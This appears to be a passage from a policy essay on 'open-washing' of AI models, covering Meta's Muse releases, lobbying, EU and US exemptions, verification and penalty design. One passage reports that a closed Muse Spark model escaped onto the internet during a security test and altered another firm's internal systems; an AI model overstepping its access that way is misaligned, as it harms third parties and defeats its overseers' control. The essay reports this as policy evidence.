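Developers do change how they describe their models, seemingly more in response to criticism and fashion than to law. DataEthics.eu reports that Mistral quickly switched to "open weight" after critics accused it of open-washing, while Meta kept calling Llama open source. Ai2 has described Olmo as open source, then as open-weight, and now as "fully open", though it published the same kinds of material throughout. Citizen Digital's *Meta releases new AI model as Zuckerberg lays out vision* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still writing about "American open source models" in August. Meta's October announcement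 of Muse Spark Open uses "open-weight".

Changes of licence would be better evidence, because the EU exemption depends on the licence. In August 2026, days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, Meta released the small Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. In October it put a restrictive licence on the much larger Muse Spark Open, which was probably too capable for the exemption anyway. A company seeking exemptions would do this, but so would one that gives away a cheap model and protects its income from an expensive one. Moonshot, by contrast, tightened Kimi's licence in July, just before enforcement began, and seems to have cared more about revenue from hosting companies than about qualifying for the EU exemption.

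### Lobbying and the July 2026 letter

In 2024 Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that companies would lobby for definitions of openness based on whatever was easiest to release. They compared open source to fair-trade coffee, a grassroots standard that, in their account, large corporations adopted and then diluted. The test the EU adopted doesn't require companies to release training data. That fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that lobbying was the cause, since the OSI also decided not to require the data and gave its own reasons.

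The largest recent campaign was Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organisations signed it. They included Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, non-profits such as EleutherAI and Mozilla, and also OpenAI and Google, which keep their main models closed.

The signatories define open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run, without mentioning licence terms or requiring developers to release training data. They open with the history of open-source software and credit open weights with similar benefits for transparency, although a programmer with source code can see far more than a researcher with weights. They consistently use the accurate term "open weight", and they concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

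They ask for more computing power for researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models, but not for an exemption from testing. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits. MacCarthy thinks the American review excluded open models partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. In MacCarthy's account, the campaign opposed possible restrictions on Chinese models and "overshot its mark".

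Officials described the exclusion to companies eleven days after the date on the letter, so the letter could have influenced it. But no published document connects the two, and officials had their own reasons to want more American open models.

### Meta's return to open weights

Meta is the best available test of whether companies open models to avoid review, because it changed course while the American rules were taking shape. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights, citing safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. In June the government was reportedly pressing Meta to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). Officials briefed companies on the framework on 4 August. Six days later Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse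 Spark 1.2.

Meta was open about wanting to avoid a fixed review. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg opposed a "rigid process and review timeline" and warned that even a month's delay could put American leadership at risk, according to TechCentral.ie.

MacCarthy uses Muse Spark to illustrate the problem with the exclusion. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it had begun selling access to the model. MacCarthy argues that a plan to publish the next version's weights is no reason to test it less. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that when Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it said the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds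 Meta had chosen for its internal risk framework.

Other facts count against evasion as the main motive. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons. A company trying to escape review would gain most by opening its strongest model. Meta also went ahead with the release in October, two months after WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models. Meta had ordinary business reasons too. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* cites customers' desire for control over their models and the rising cost of running AI. Lighter review may have made the decision easier, but the public record doesn't show that Meta would have decided differently without it.

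### The figures on Chinese models

In its figures on open-washing, *Free, Open, and Untouchable* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) reports that 97% of Chinese open-source and general-purpose models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data, and that 88% are accessible in the EU.

The article attributes these figures to "a review" without naming the reviewer or the models, or defining "permissive" or "basic". No original study appears to be public, so the percentages shouldn't be used as evidence. The general pattern is plausible. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), which covers leading open models up to August 2025, finds that few firms anywhere provide full training data.

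Cerqueira Da Costa's figures wouldn't support the article's conclusion even if they were accurate. The article treats undisclosed training data as a failure to meet the EU's legal definition of open source, but that definition doesn't require training data, and the separate duty to publish a summary of it doesn't yet apply to older models. A developer that publishes weights under the MIT licence, keeps the data secret and calls the model open-weight isn't open-washing either, because the description is true.

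### Other reasons for the same behaviour

Companies were overstating how open their models were well before any law rewarded it. The European Open Source AI Index team traces the practice to 2018, when Google marketed its language model BERT as open source. Meta called Llama 2 open source in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and news outlets repeated the label for both Llama 2 and Llama 3.

The EU exemption may also be too small to influence developers much. It saves them some paperwork and doesn't apply to the most capable models. When the Act was still a draft, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected the exemption to make open-source status highly attractive. The European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of their study, now states that the Act has no specific exception for open-source models, only somewhat lighter scrutiny. The American exclusion could be worth more to a company in close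 competition.

Developers have reasons other than exemptions to keep their data secret. Tech Policy Press says they became more secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. Closed developers also withhold their data, even though they have no open-model exemption to gain. A missing dataset is therefore poor evidence that a company is gaming an exemption, although it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to audit the model.

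Companies' overstatement of openness is therefore well documented, and concern for reputation is enough to explain most of it. There is little public evidence that companies mislabel models to gain exemptions. Internal documents could settle particular cases, and so could a change in the rules. If the White House began reviewing powerful open models and several companies then stopped publishing them, the exclusion would look much more important than it does now. Lawmakers don't have to wait for proof of motive, though, because they can remove a bad incentive before anyone acts on it.

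### Matching the definition to the duty

The simplest remedy is to define "open" separately for each duty, based on the reason for exempting open models from it. Openness is irrelevant to safety testing before release. Third Way, an American think tank, proposes mandatory review of frontier models, which it defines by training volume and capability. In the invented example, V would fall to zero, removing the developer's reason to release the doubtful model publicly.

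Some useful open models would then be released later, and a small developer might give up on one altogether. A high capability threshold would limit these effects, which closed developers would already face.

Component checklists help with the other duties. A regulator can confirm that a developer has published its filtering code far more easily than it can decide whether a model is "open". A checklist also allows honest partial releases, since a developer can mark some data as withheld and explain why. Exemption from each duty should depend on the specific items that replace that duty, not on a total score, which could reward developers for publishing the easy items.

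### Checking claims and punishing false ones

Developers currently decide for themselves whether they qualify for the EU exemption. Regulators had some means of checking them even in April, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so Cerqueira Da Costa's claim that they have none is too strong. The weakness is that an exempt developer may have no records to hand over. A law could require exempt developers to keep a private record of their training runs, with digital fingerprints of the data, and produce it if asked.

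Outside certifiers could inspect such records, which would raise p most where it is lowest. They would need some independence from the companies that pay them, and clear standards, without which their certificates would only add false assurance. Random checks on larger developers make more sense than inspecting every hobby project.

Penalties can make up for weak detection, but only to a point. In the invented example, a developer gains 2 from the false claim about data before any penalty. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 to deter the claim, twice the original figure. If the chance is 25%, it need only exceed 8. Better checking is therefore fairer than very large fines, which would frighten honest developers while the meaning of "open source AI" is in dispute. A sensible law would punish knowingly false statements of fact, such as an understated figure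 for computing power, and let people correct a misused label.

Fines also have little effect on a developer with no staff, assets or customers in the EU. Cerqueira Da Costa's example is the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which has refused to pay about €100 million in European privacy fines. Regulators could instead act through the websites and cloud companies that host a model. That would stop most businesses from using the model, but not someone who already has a copy.

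### Trading antitrust protection for weights

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Gupta, Fuller and Speer, October 2026) would require open releases from companies that claim an exemption, instead of exempting models because they are open. AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

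The protection has some value, since Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at rivals about security problems. The proposal also avoids the worst feature of the American exclusion, because models are evaluated before their weights are released. Developers have to be open to get the protection, but openness doesn't exempt them from the evaluation.

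A reluctant company could still meet the terms while giving up little. It might offer a model two generations old as "capable", or one so large that few customers could run it. It could use a licence like Llama 4's to keep rivals away from the weights. It could also submit one version for evaluation and publish another. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. A company could even welcome a failed risk evaluation, since it wouldn't have to release the model and might keep its protection. An evaluator, however, might feel pressure to pass a dangerous model to avoid delaying the schedule.

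Congress could close most of these gaps by tying the release to the company's best model, for example by requiring comparable test scores within a year. It could also set minimum licence terms, have evaluators check the fingerprint of the published weights, and suspend the protection after repeated failures. Even then the public would get only weights, so an auditor still couldn't learn from the release what the company had filtered out.

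*Position* (2025), a paper aimed at safety research, instead proposes requiring leading laboratories to publish small "analog" versions of their frontier models after a delay. These would be cheaper to study and less dangerous to release. They would be useful only if findings about the small model carried over to the large one, so a laboratory could meet the requirement but defeat its purpose by training the small model on different data. To detect this, an inspector would have to compare the training data and code of both models, the material developers are least willing to show.
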